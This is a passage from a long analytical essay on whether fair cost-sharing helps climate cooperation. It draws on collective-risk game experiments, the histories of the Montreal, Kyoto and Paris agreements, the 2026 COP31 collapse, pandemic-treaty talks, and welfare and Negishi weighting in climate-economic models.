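Maltais doubts that paying for action with debt would persuade people who have refused every other plan. Governments can borrow only so much, and a generation unwilling to make sacrifices for later people would rather spend the borrowed money on its own schools and hospitals. On that account, even debt-financed action, which is supposed to cost the present generation nothing, would leave it with less to spend on itself.

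A and B could divide the cost between generations. At a 2% rate, if people now paid $20 billion by consuming less and $58 billion by investing less, later people would be $180 billion better off. At 3%, later people could repay up to $31 billion of the cost without ending up worse off, and people now would have to bear the other $47 billion.

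## Does a fair split make states more willing to cooperate?

Both governments have to sign any agreement on how A and B divide the $78 billion, whether with each other or with their descendants. On the bargaining view, B will agree to pay $66.6 billion because it still ends up $2.4 billion better off, and arguments about who owes what only make agreement harder. Critics expect B to reject terms it finds exploitative. If they are right, a fair split also makes agreement more likely.

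Much of the evidence fits both positions, because both predict that a state will join if the terms are generous enough. They differ on whether a state would reject a deal that benefits it because the split is unfair, and whether it would contribute more than it stands to gain because it thinks it should.

Individuals do turn down such deals. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran in 1982, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Both get nothing if the offer is rejected, yet players reject offers of less than a fifth of the sum about half the time. B's response to Nash's bargain would depend on whether B thinks the two states are dividing the gain or the cost. The bargain gives B half of the $4.8 billion gain, a share most players would accept, but it also has B pay 85% of the cost.

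### Six players and a target

Most climate experiments adapt a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing it all. If everyone gave €2 a round, the group would reach the target and each player would keep €20.

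| Risk of losing everything if the group falls short | Average payoff if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Selfish players would be expected to fail at a 10% risk, because success costs more than it is worth. At a 90% risk, half the groups still failed, even though everyone would have been far better off succeeding.

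Those players all started with equal amounts of money. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game at a 50% risk with 240 students in 40 groups, and made half the groups unequal. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it paid in €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so when the players began choosing for themselves, three had €28 left and three still had €40. The richer players had more because they had not yet paid, which loosely resembles A's position after two centuries of emissions. In half of the groups, players could also announce how much they planned to give, but the announcements were not binding.

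| Groups that reached €120 | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players made up the difference, and everyone had contributed about €20 by the end. In those that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for inaction by the rich, and that early generosity from the rich is decisive.

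The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. With only ten groups of each kind, a difference as large as five successes versus two would appear about a third of the time even if inequality had no effect. The groups also chose their own splits, so an unfair split and a failure could have the same cause. The failing unequal groups were €27 short on average. If everyone's fair share was €20, then €21.50 of that shortfall came from rich players giving too little and €5.50 from poor players, so any protest by the poor can explain only about a fifth of it.

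### Poorer players often pay more than their share

In two later experiments, groups succeeded with splits that most people would call unfair. For *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four. Two players had £20 and two had £10, and the group had to collect £30 or its members would face a 50% risk of losing their remaining money. Before playing, participants said, on average, that a rich player should give £7.50 and a poor one £4.04. These amounts add up to only £23.08 for a group, so the groups would have missed the target if everyone had given them.

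Yet 80% of the groups succeeded, because players gave more than that. The poor exceeded their supposed fair share by the most. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, found the same pattern among 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. In their unequal groups, six players started with €20 to €60 each and had to collect €120, at a 90% risk. Every group reached the target.

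| Players | Share of their money they gave | If all players gave the same sum | If all gave the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthouse and colleagues, starting with £10 | 62.3% | 75% | 50% |
| Malthouse and colleagues, starting with £20 | 47.6% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Vicens and colleagues, starting with €20 | 71.4% | 100% | 50% |
| Vicens and colleagues, starting with €60 | 46.6% | 33% | 50% |

The results fall between the same sum per person and the same share of income, two of the meanings of "equal" that A and B considered. The design probably contributed to this. Equal sums were the obvious plan because every player chose from the same menu of amounts, and a group would hit its target exactly if everyone always picked the middle amount.

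In the successful groups in Malthouse and colleagues' experiment, the £10 players gave 67.8% of their money and kept about £3.20. If nobody had given anything, they would have had an even chance of keeping £10 or nothing, worth £5 on average. Some people would prefer a certain £3.20 to that gamble, and by the later rounds players could not recover what they had already given. Still, these players did not insist on a fair share. Whether the rich had earned their advantage or won it in a lottery made no clear difference to what either side gave.

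The poor players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment may have been less forgiving because they had watched the rich pay nothing for three rounds. If so, unequal wealth harms cooperation less than an unequal record of past contributions, which would favour charging states for their past emissions rather than for their wealth. But these experiments were not designed to test that, and they differ in several other ways.

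Inequality reduces cooperation more in games without a target. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, players gave an average of 9.0 units to a shared account when inequality was weak and 5.1 when it was strong. A foreseeable disaster seems to push poor players to contribute as much as is needed to prevent it. Slowly rising damage, which is closer to the threat facing A and B, gives them less reason to do so.

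### Leaving something for the next group

The players in those games all stood to gain from their own group's success. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a version in which the benefits could go to other people. Each group's six players had €40 each and again had to collect €120. If they succeeded, some groups would receive an extra €45 per player the next day, and others would receive it seven weeks later. For the remaining 11 groups, the reward would pay for planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later. Delay reduced cooperation, and all 11 tree-planting groups failed, although one collected €116.

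According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, Milinski said the idea came from a 1995 essay by Schelling. The trees were not a clean test of concern for future people, because they both delayed the reward and replaced private cash with a small public good. Players might have been nearly as reluctant to plant trees that would benefit strangers next week.

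In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues better isolated the effect on later people. Each generation was five players who shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, all later generations got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

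Of the players who decided for themselves, 68% took 10 units or fewer, but only 4 of the 18 pools that passed to a second generation were still full, and none lasted to the fourth. A single player can exhaust the pool, because if four players take 10 units and one takes 20, the total is 60. With 68% of players taking 10 units or fewer, the chance that all five members of a random group do so is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

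In other groups, each player proposed an amount and everybody received the middle proposal. All 20 of these pools survived in every generation. The middle proposal is restrained if at least three of the five players are, and when 68% of players are restrained, about 81% of random groups have at least three. Under voting, the share of restrained players rose to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. Voting failed when it covered only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on these choices, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting.

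In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the test with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. Voting still sustained cooperation when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50.

These results are encouraging for decisions inside a state, where a majority can bind everyone. International agreements look much more like partial voting, because no vote binds a state that stays out. Hauser and colleagues make this comparison for Kyoto.

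### How far the games apply to states

Some of the players were not students, so the usual objection to student volunteers matters less. The larger problem is that governments face different choices, since they can pay each other, draft contracts and impose tariffs. In the games with a target, all players who missed it risked losing everything, whereas waiting costs B five times as much as it costs A. The players also knew exactly how much they had to collect, but Tavoni and colleagues warn that real climate change involves gradual damage and uncertain thresholds.

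Balmford and colleagues note that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide for their voters. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, reports a version of the game with 18 players divided into six "countries" of three. According to the title, extortionate strategies dominated, which suggests that tough negotiators can get others to pay for them.

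The games are therefore good evidence of how ordinary people feel and act when they face an unfair split, but not of whether B's government would sign.

### What negotiators and voters say

People tend to think the rule that favours them is the fairest. After the game, Tavoni and colleagues asked players whether the rich should have given more in the rounds where players chose freely, and 90% of the poor players agreed, compared with 62% of the rich. Malthouse and colleagues found a similar difference in the rules that players favoured, but rich and poor players named similar amounts.

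Andreas Lange and colleagues surveyed people around the world who worked on climate policy for *On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010), asking which equity rules each region supported. Respondents mostly said that regions supported the rules that would cost them least. They were also more likely to attribute generous motives to their own region's arguments than to those of other regions. The survey measures perceptions, which may be more cynical than the truth, but people who expect self-interest are likely to discount appeals to fairness.

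Equity arguments could help states cooperate even if every state uses them selfishly. Unlike a state that simply demands more, a state that claims "each person has an equal right to emit" has to accept what that rule implies in other cases.

Voters in rich countries seem more generous than their governments. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked people in the United States and four European countries about a worldwide limit on emissions, with the revenue shared equally among everyone in the world. Respondents were told that the average person in their own country would lose money. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported it. This comes close to supporting the critics of the bargaining view, because it suggests that A's citizens might accept paying more than they gain.

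Survey respondents do not have to pay for the policies they support, however. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights, and two years later they approved a climate law that relied on subsidies. Neither vote was about payments to other countries, but together they suggest that support shrinks when voters can see what a policy will cost them.

People's beliefs about each other may matter as much as how fair the split is. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69% would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of their fellow citizens would. Someone who gives only if others do will give too little because of this underestimate.

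### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The best real-world evidence that a fair split encourages cooperation is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, and India's government argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay for the repair. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country in the UN had ratified the treaty.

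The fund was fair in procedure too, since rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. But it was also a side payment that covered roughly what joining would cost, so the bargaining view predicts the same result. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join. Rich countries had strong reasons of their own to pay. A US government estimate put the country's cost at about $21 billion and its benefits at well over $1 trillion, even if it acted alone. Montreal shows that paying poorer countries can bring them in, but it is impossible to tell whether they would have accepted the same money without the principle behind it.

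Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had to cut their emissions, on the basis of responsibility and ability to pay. That summer, before the talks finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound developed countries but set no commitments for developing ones. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving. Buying enough permits to meet its target would have cost about C$14 billion, and its government complained that the treaty did not cover the United States or China. Both decisions came with complaints about fairness, but cost explains them at least as well. Still, the Senate vote suggests that fairness was at least a useful argument for those who wanted to stay out.

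The 2015 Paris Agreement largely avoids the question of a fair split by letting each state choose its own target instead of dividing the effort among them. Nearly every state joined, but the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. In 2017, President Trump justified the first departure by calling the agreement unfair to the country.

The argument over shares is now mostly about money. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, and they first reached that amount in 2022. At the 2024 conference in Baku, states agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and India's delegate denounced the decision moments after it passed. The goal is below the smallest of the finance estimates by Dekker and colleagues, $0.5 trillion in 2030, although the two figures count somewhat different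 things. Developing countries accepted a sum that many of them called unfair, and none left the Paris Agreement over it. That favours the bargaining view, since $300 billion is better than nothing. But states can also respond to a poor deal by setting weaker targets, which would show up only later.

### The collapse in Antalya

The latest annual climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main political text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that it was the longest in the history of the talks, and that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact". Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026) reports that the draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid cuts. It set ambitions for electricity and for capturing carbon dioxide, but did not recognise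 that countries need to move away from fossil fuels.

The states that rejected the COP31 cover deal blame its failure to mention fossil fuels. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the European Union, called a climate text with no reference to fossil fuels "unconscionable", according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). On this account, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers blocked wording that more than 130 countries supported. Many small nations also rejected the pact, according to Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026).

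Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give the other side's account for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Relying partly on unnamed sources, they say the European Union threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to adopt it despite its weakness on finance. Some negotiating groups complained that the hosts had stopped consulting them on 19 November. One delegate accused rich countries of hypocrisy for seeking gas deals in Africa while demanding an end to fossil fuels.

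Chatterjee and Kung also dispute the figure of 130, saying that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the European demand. Fewer than 200 countries were at the talks, so both counts cannot be right if they refer to the same proposal. They may refer to different ones, because the 130 countries reportedly wanted to repeat a promise made in 2023, whereas Chatterjee and Kung discuss support for a detailed plan to carry it out.

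Neither account quite shows a poor state rejecting a deal because the costs were split unfairly. Many developing countries thought the finance terms were unfair and were still willing to adopt the text, though accepting a political declaration costs much less than accepting a $66.6 billion payment. The states that refused mostly objected that the pact did too little, a complaint as much about its total effect as about its distribution. Unfair finance may still have made agreement harder earlier in the process. A government that expects no help in replacing its coal or gas has less reason to accept strong wording about giving them up, and Carbon Brief reports that a proposed $120 billion target for helping countries adapt to climate change remained undecided.

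Critics of the pact would say a bad deal can be worse than none. Fatima Eisam-Eldeen, who studies fossil fuels at the University of Barcelona, argued in the allAfrica report that the failure at least kept "false solutions" out of an official text. Her argument makes sense if the next conference produces a stronger deal, but otherwise the refusal has wasted a year.

### Vaccines in return for samples

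The poorest states have little to withhold in climate talks, but they have more leverage in negotiations over disease, because vaccine makers need samples and genetic data from wherever an outbreak begins. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. This is probably the clearest case of a state withdrawing cooperation because it found the exchange unfair. It was also effective bargaining, since states agreed in 2011 on a system for sharing flu samples and the resulting benefits.

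The World Health Assembly extended this idea to other diseases when it adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and medicines, at least half of it as a donation. The details are to go in an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", and states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex.

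Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex. In June, an open letter from WHO and Brasília to the leaders of the G7, G20 and BRICS (2026) urged them to help finish it. When talks resumed in September, almost every regional bloc that spoke raised the issue of contracts, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Developing countries want drug companies legally bound to deliver. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the round ended without consensus, though positions had moved closer. States were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who should oversee it. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target for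 adoption.

The delay shows how demands for fairness can slow an agreement. Developing countries could have accepted a vaguer promise in 2026, but many remember waiting for Covid vaccines while rich countries bought far more doses than they needed, so they put little value on a promise without a contract. Their demand for a contract is both about fairness and a sensible precaution against a partner who may not deliver.

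### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could get closer to an answer by setting the split themselves. They could offer groups a contract that benefits every player, randomly make its terms fair or unfair, and count how many poor players reject it. Giving players unequal losses would make the game more like the choice facing A and B, and players could elect representatives to decide for them. Researchers could also ask negotiators whether they would accept invented treaties with randomly varied cost shares, although negotiators would have reasons to hide how much they would accept.

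The Pandemic Agreement may offer a test of whether a fair split increases cooperation. If the Assembly adopts the annex, researchers can compare how quickly countries share samples before and after it takes effect. They can also check whether countries that would benefit refuse to ratify, and what reasons they give. Treaties are few and differ in many ways, so one case would not settle the question.

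For A and B, we still need to know the most that B's parliament would pay before it preferred no treaty. If B's sense of fairness sets that limit at $60 billion, below the $69.0 billion that the project is worth to B, the deal fails unless A's voters are willing to pay $18 billion, which is $4.2 billion more than A gains. If the deal fails, both states are worse off than under the unfair split.

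## Does protecting future people burden poor countries today?

If B's parliament rejects an unfair split, it also decides for later people in B, who will then suffer $500 billion of damage. Supporters and opponents of the deal could both appeal to fairness. Paying for the project would require people in B who earn $6,000 a year to give up money to protect descendants who will be more than four times richer if growth continues at 1.5% a year.

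It is sometimes impossible to meet every demand of fairness at once. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) gives a medical example. If a treatment works better for some groups than for others, doctors cannot both treat every group at the same rate and achieve equal cure rates. A and B have an easier problem, because A could pay and nobody poor today would lose. Conflict arises if B pays, or if A pays with money it would otherwise have spent on B's people now.

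### Against future generations, and in their defence

The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys thinks talk about future generations has made this conflict harder to see. In *Against Future Generations* (2022), he examines how climate debate uses ideas of sacrifice and legacy, scenarios of the future and discounting. He concludes that people who appeal to future generations give up urgent, concrete responsibilities to people alive today by taking on a nominal responsibility for an abstract future.

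Suppose A's president says that "our generation must make sacrifices for our grandchildren". "Our generation" groups people on $60,000 with people on $6,000, and leaves out that A released 80% of the gas. Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu (2024), in *The protection of future generations as a key to transform international law*, read Humphreys as warning that developed states could use a vague commitment to future people to avoid their duties to the societies that suffer most from environmental damage and did least to cause it.

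Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that Humphreys views the debate too narrowly. Drawing on indigenous law, court decisions and legal practice, they argue that the idea of protecting future generations can help people seek justice if scholars and lawyers keep working with the communities most affected. Some indigenous peoples, for example, see themselves as wardens of land to which their descendants are equally entitled. Colombian courts took future generations into account when they gave legal protection to the Atrato river and the Amazon.

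The climate case before the International Court of Justice also counts against the idea that language about future generations mainly serves rich states. Vanuatu, a poor Pacific island state badly exposed to climate change, led the campaign for the Court's opinion. It argued that states must respect and ensure the rights of future generations, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*. Vanuatu evidently saw no conflict between defending its living citizens and defending later ones.

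Humphreys answered the critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023). In *No future for future generations*, Jones makes a related complaint, arguing that environmental law's concept of future generations is "deeply exclusionary" because lawyers who use it have only some humans in mind. Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu partly accept this criticism. They would interpret duties to future generations as including fairness within each generation, and would require anyone who represents future people to include disadvantaged groups.

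Speeches and lawsuits cannot show whether concern for future people actually reduces help for people alive today, but the example of A and B can at least show when the two compete.

### What a dollar is worth to whom

A welfare weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Economists usually set it with inequality aversion (η), the same number that appears in the Ramsey rule for discounting:

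weight = (income of the person who pays ÷ income of the person who gains)^η

The table leaves out pure time preference (δ) and shows how much a dollar counts compared with a dollar for someone in A today.

| Who receives the dollar | Average income | η = 1 | η = 1.25 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in A today | $60,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone in B today | $6,000 | 10 | 17.8 | 100 |
| Someone in B in 100 years | $26,600 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
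| Someone in A in 100 years | $266,000 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

With an η of 1.25, a dollar for someone in B in 100 years does as much good as $2.80 would do for someone in A today, but only as much as 16 cents would do for someone in B today. At an η of 2, these figures become $5.10 and 5 cents. So a stronger dislike of inequality (a higher η) is a reason for A to pay more for the future and for B to pay less.

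### The verdict depends on who pays

To compare the ways of dividing the $78 billion, an analyst can convert every cost and benefit into dollars for someone in B today. With η at 1.25, the $600 billion of avoided damage is worth $78.6 billion if δ is zero, nearly all of it from the damage avoided in B, and $47.8 billion if δ is 0.5%. A dollar that A pays counts as less than 6 cents.

| Who pays the $78 billion | Weighted cost | Better choice if δ is zero | Better choice if δ is 0.5% |
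|---|---|---|---|
| A pays everything | $4.4 billion | Act | Act |
| A pays $60 billion, B $18 billion (equal shares of income) | $21.4 billion | Act | Act |
| A pays $11.4 billion, B $66.6 billion (Nash's bargain) | $67.2 billion | Act | Wait |
| B pays everything | $78 billion | Act, barely | Wait |

With δ at 0.5%, acting is better only if B pays less than about $46 billion. Even with δ at zero, raising η slightly, to 1.3, makes waiting better if B pays the full cost. People who count every generation equally can therefore still reject the project because of who pays for it.

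Humphreys's worry has some force even when A pays. Suppose A could instead give the $78 billion to B's people now, about $260 each. With η at 1.25 and δ at zero, the cash would do almost exactly as much good as the project. With η at 1, the project would do about 1.5 times as much good as the cash, and with η at 2, the cash would do three times as much good as the project. Thomas Schelling likewise found it odd that rich countries might make large sacrifices for people in developing countries a century from now while giving so little to the poorer people there today.

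This comparison matters only if A would hand over the cash. If A's government cancels the project and cuts its own taxes, it helps neither group.

### Negishi weights

Many of the models that economists use to recommend carbon prices ignore the difference between a dollar in a poor country and a dollar in a rich one. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) explains how. Integrated assessment models link the economy to the climate, and some are used to find the policy that produces the most total wellbeing across the world's regions. If a dollar does more good in a poor region, the best policy in such a model is to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Modellers wanted advice about carbon, not a plan to redistribute the world's income, so they added weights, based on a theorem by the economist Takashi Negishi, that cancel the extra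 value of a dollar in a poor region.

1. They run the model without any trade or transfers between regions.
2. For each region and period, they calculate how much good an extra dollar does, and set the region's weight to one divided by that number.
3. They multiply each region's wellbeing by its weight and run the model again.

In the example, with η at 1.25, wellbeing in A would get 17.8 times the weight of wellbeing in B. This cancels the greater value of a dollar in B, so moving money from A to B no longer appears to do any good.

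Because modellers calculate new weights for each period, the weights remove the effect of inequality between regions but not between dates. B's later people still count for less because they are richer than their ancestors, but being poorer than A's people today does not make them count for more. The project is then worth $93 billion, whoever pays for it. Ordinary discounting gave the same value, because adding dollars across countries without adjusting for income has the same effect as using Negishi weights.

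Stanton objects that modellers accept that extra money is worth less to richer people when this favours the present, but drop the idea when it would favour poor regions. The weights they use also, in effect, give more importance to wellbeing in rich regions, and Stanton thinks most people who use the results do not know this.

Lang (2026) reports in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang chose these weights because they considered large transfers politically unrealistic and wanted one carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost. Nordhaus has also said that the calculation simulates competitive markets and has no ethical force if the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable. This is a fair defence of using the weights to simulate markets, but it gives up the claim that the resulting carbon price is best for the world,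 and officials are likely to read the price that way.

Stanton suggests four ways out:

- Modellers could keep the weights but explain their effect.
- They could publish results with and without the weights, and allow redistribution in the second set.
- They could maximise total income and ignore the declining value of money over time as well as between regions. In the example, with δ at zero, the project would be worth the full $600 billion.
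- They could use models that estimate the effects of given policies without searching for the one that maximises wellbeing.

The second seems most useful to negotiators, because the gap between the two results would show how much a recommendation depends on ignoring poverty.

### Putting inequality between countries back

Lang compared Negishi weights with equal weights for everyone's wellbeing, and assumed that no money moves between countries. Suppose another tonne of emissions does $10 of harm in A and $50 in B, soon enough that today's incomes apply, and that η is 1. With Negishi weights, the best carbon price is the total harm, $60 a tonne in both states. With equal weights, each state's price is the harm converted into that state's own dollars:

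- In A: $10 + (10 × $50) = $510
- In B: ($10 ÷ 10) + $50 = $51

A should cut much more and B slightly less. Total emissions could still rise if nearly all the possible cuts were in B, because B's price is lower. Lang's theory therefore doesn't determine whether total emissions rise or fall, so he also ran simulations with RICE, Nordhaus's regional model. In these, equal weights reduced total emissions by 21% compared with Negishi weights.

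When Lang required the same carbon price everywhere, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. He compares Negishi weights to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights roughly to "one person, one vote". If A wanted a price of $40 and B wanted $100, weighting votes by income would give a price of about $54, and weighting them by population would give $85. In the simulations, Africa preferred a price more than twice as high as the United States did, because it has the highest damages from extra emissions and the fastest population growth.

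A 15% rise is small compared with the effect of the discount rate, since using Stern's rate raised Nordhaus's recommended tax about tenfold. Inequality within regions may matter much more. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) splits each region into income groups and finds that damage concentrated on the poorest could affect the best carbon price as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus does.

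Suppose the poorest fifth of B, 60 million people, earn $2,000 each now and will earn about $8,900 each in a century. If damage is proportional to income, each of them loses about $560. If all $500 billion of damage falls on them, each loses about $8,300 and has about $530 left, far less than their ancestors earn today. The calculation should then give them a very high weight, even though the average person in B is still much richer than today. The argument that later people need less help because they will be richer does not hold for the people who suffer the damage.

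Other economists use weights when they calculate the social cost of carbon. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* defines this cost as the loss of consumption by the current generation that would be as bad as the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Prest and colleagues (2024) found that weighting by income increases it. Lang notes that such studies usually estimate the harm on a path that emissions might actually follow, whereas Lang looks for the best path. The UK used an income-weighted figure in its regulations in the early 2000s.

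"The current generation" is too vague a unit for this calculation because its members have very different incomes. With η at 1.25 and δ at zero, the same avoided damage in A and B is worth about $1,400 billion in A's dollars or $79 billion in B's. A weighted social cost of carbon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose dollars it is measured in.

Economists can also use a different η for each comparison. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* presents a method that separates aversion to inequality over time from aversion to inequality between regions. If aversion over time stays at 1.25 and aversion between regions is zero, a dollar for someone in B in 100 years counts as much as 16 cents from A today. If aversion between regions is 0.5, the dollar counts as much as 49 cents, and if it is 1.25, as much as $2.80. Someone can therefore discount heavily for growth and still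 care a great deal, or not at all, about poverty abroad. But anyone who sets the two numbers far apart needs to explain why a gap in income matters more between centuries than between countries, or the reverse.

### A planner with four possible instructions

Lecocq and Hourcade (2003), in *Equitable Provision of Long-Term Public Goods*, model the problem as one for the chair of a climate conference, who makes states a take-it-or-leave-it offer in the final hours. The offer covers two periods, now and the future. The chair may not use the agreement to redistribute wealth, and so uses Negishi weights. States give the chair instructions on two points:

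- **Whose descendants count.** Each state cares about future damage only to its own people ("dynastic" solidarity), or about future damage to everyone ("universal" solidarity).
- **Whose power counts.** The chair keeps today's weights for the future (the "status quo"), or updates them as incomes change.

In the first period, all four combinations divide the costs in the same way. If η is 1, each person pays in proportion to income, which is the equal-shares split that A and B considered earlier. Lecocq and Hourcade calculated that the average European, then 46 times richer than the average Indian, should pay 46 times as much. States could agree on this rule without first settling how much to cut or who will suffer most.

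Keeping today's weights has a perverse effect in the second period. Suppose incomes triple to $180,000 in A and quadruple to $24,000 in B. The chair still gives people in A ten times the weight of people in B, so taking a dollar from B now appears to do 25% less harm than taking one from A. The chair therefore charges B first, although B is still far poorer. Lecocq and Hourcade expect fast-growing countries to reject such a plan or abandon it later. They compare it to the UN Security Council, whose membership still reflects an old balance of power.

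If the chair updates the weights, each country's total bill (its payments plus the damage it suffers) is proportional to its income, so a country that suffers more damage pays less towards cutting emissions. A country that suffers enough damage pays nothing and may still have the heaviest total bill, because the ban on redistribution prevents anyone from compensating it.

The total amount of emission cuts depends on whose descendants count. In a simulation by Lecocq and Hourcade, unchecked climate change could cost the rich region 2% of its income and the poor region 8%. The best policy cut emissions by an average of 33% over the two periods when each region cared only about its own people, and by 45% when each also cared about damage elsewhere. The simulation assumed that the worst possible damage worldwide would reduce everyone's wellbeing by an extra 1%, and Lecocq and Hourcade acknowledge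 that the size of the increase depends entirely on such assumptions.

They also give selfish reasons for caring about everyone's descendants. Nobody knows exactly where the damage will fall, and disasters abroad can lead to migration and instability at home.

Without universal solidarity, the best total changed by less than 0.1% when Lecocq and Hourcade shifted damage from 5% of income in each region to 12% in the poor region and 2.1% in the rich one. This is what we would expect from Stanton's criticism, since Negishi weights count a dollar of damage the same wherever it falls.

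### Which results need money to cross borders

Lang's results do not depend on transfers, because each state pays for its own cuts. Dennig and colleagues' finding about damage to the poorest groups does not depend on transfers either. Both show what states should do if they care about poverty but will not send each other money.

Lecocq and Hourcade's rule for sharing costs requires money to move between countries. In their model, all countries pay into a common fund, which pays for emissions cuts wherever they are cheapest. If most of the cheap cuts are in B, A's $60 billion has to pay for cuts there. This does not break their ban on redistribution, because the money covers the cost of the cuts and does not make B richer. Kotlikoff and colleagues' plan to give every region and generation the same gain requires much larger payments.

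Accounting for poverty through different carbon prices, without transfers, also wastes money. With Lang's equal weights, A would spend up to $510 to avoid a tonne of emissions at home when B could avoid one for about $51. If A paid B to cut emissions instead, $510 would avoid about ten tonnes. Different prices could also lead factories to move from A to B, although import charges could limit this. With transfers, both states could keep the same carbon price and the richer one would still bear the cost.

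The most important question for A and B is whether A pays. If B's government starts the project because A has promised $60 billion, and A then pays nothing, B must pay the whole $78 billion itself. With a δ of 0.5%, B's government would have done better to wait. B's negotiators therefore have a good reason to ask for the money before the work begins, even if they care as much about people in 2126 as anyone in A does.

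## Who bears the risk of a very bad outcome?

Nobody knows how bad the damage will be, which gives B's negotiators another reason to dislike waiting. Until now the $600 billion of damage has been certain. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of $6,000 billion of damage in 100 years and a 90% chance of none, with five-sixths of any damage still falling on B. The expected damage, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is still $600 billion. At a 2% discount rate that is still worth $83 billion today, so the two threats count the same in the ordinary calculation.

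They are very different for B. After a century of 1.5% growth, A's people will together earn about $26.6 trillion a year and B's people about $8.0 trillion.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage, with either threat | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Income lost if the damage is certain | 0.4% | 6% |
| Income lost if the disaster happens | 4% | 63% |
| Rise in expected loss of wellbeing when the risk replaces the certain damage (η = 1) | 2% | 52% |
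| The same, if η = 2 | 4% | 151% |

With an η of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, losing half of one's income hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. But losing 63% of income hurts about 15 times as much as losing 6%, even though the loss is only ten times as large. Welfare weights, which count a poorer person's dollar for more, would widen the gap between A and B.

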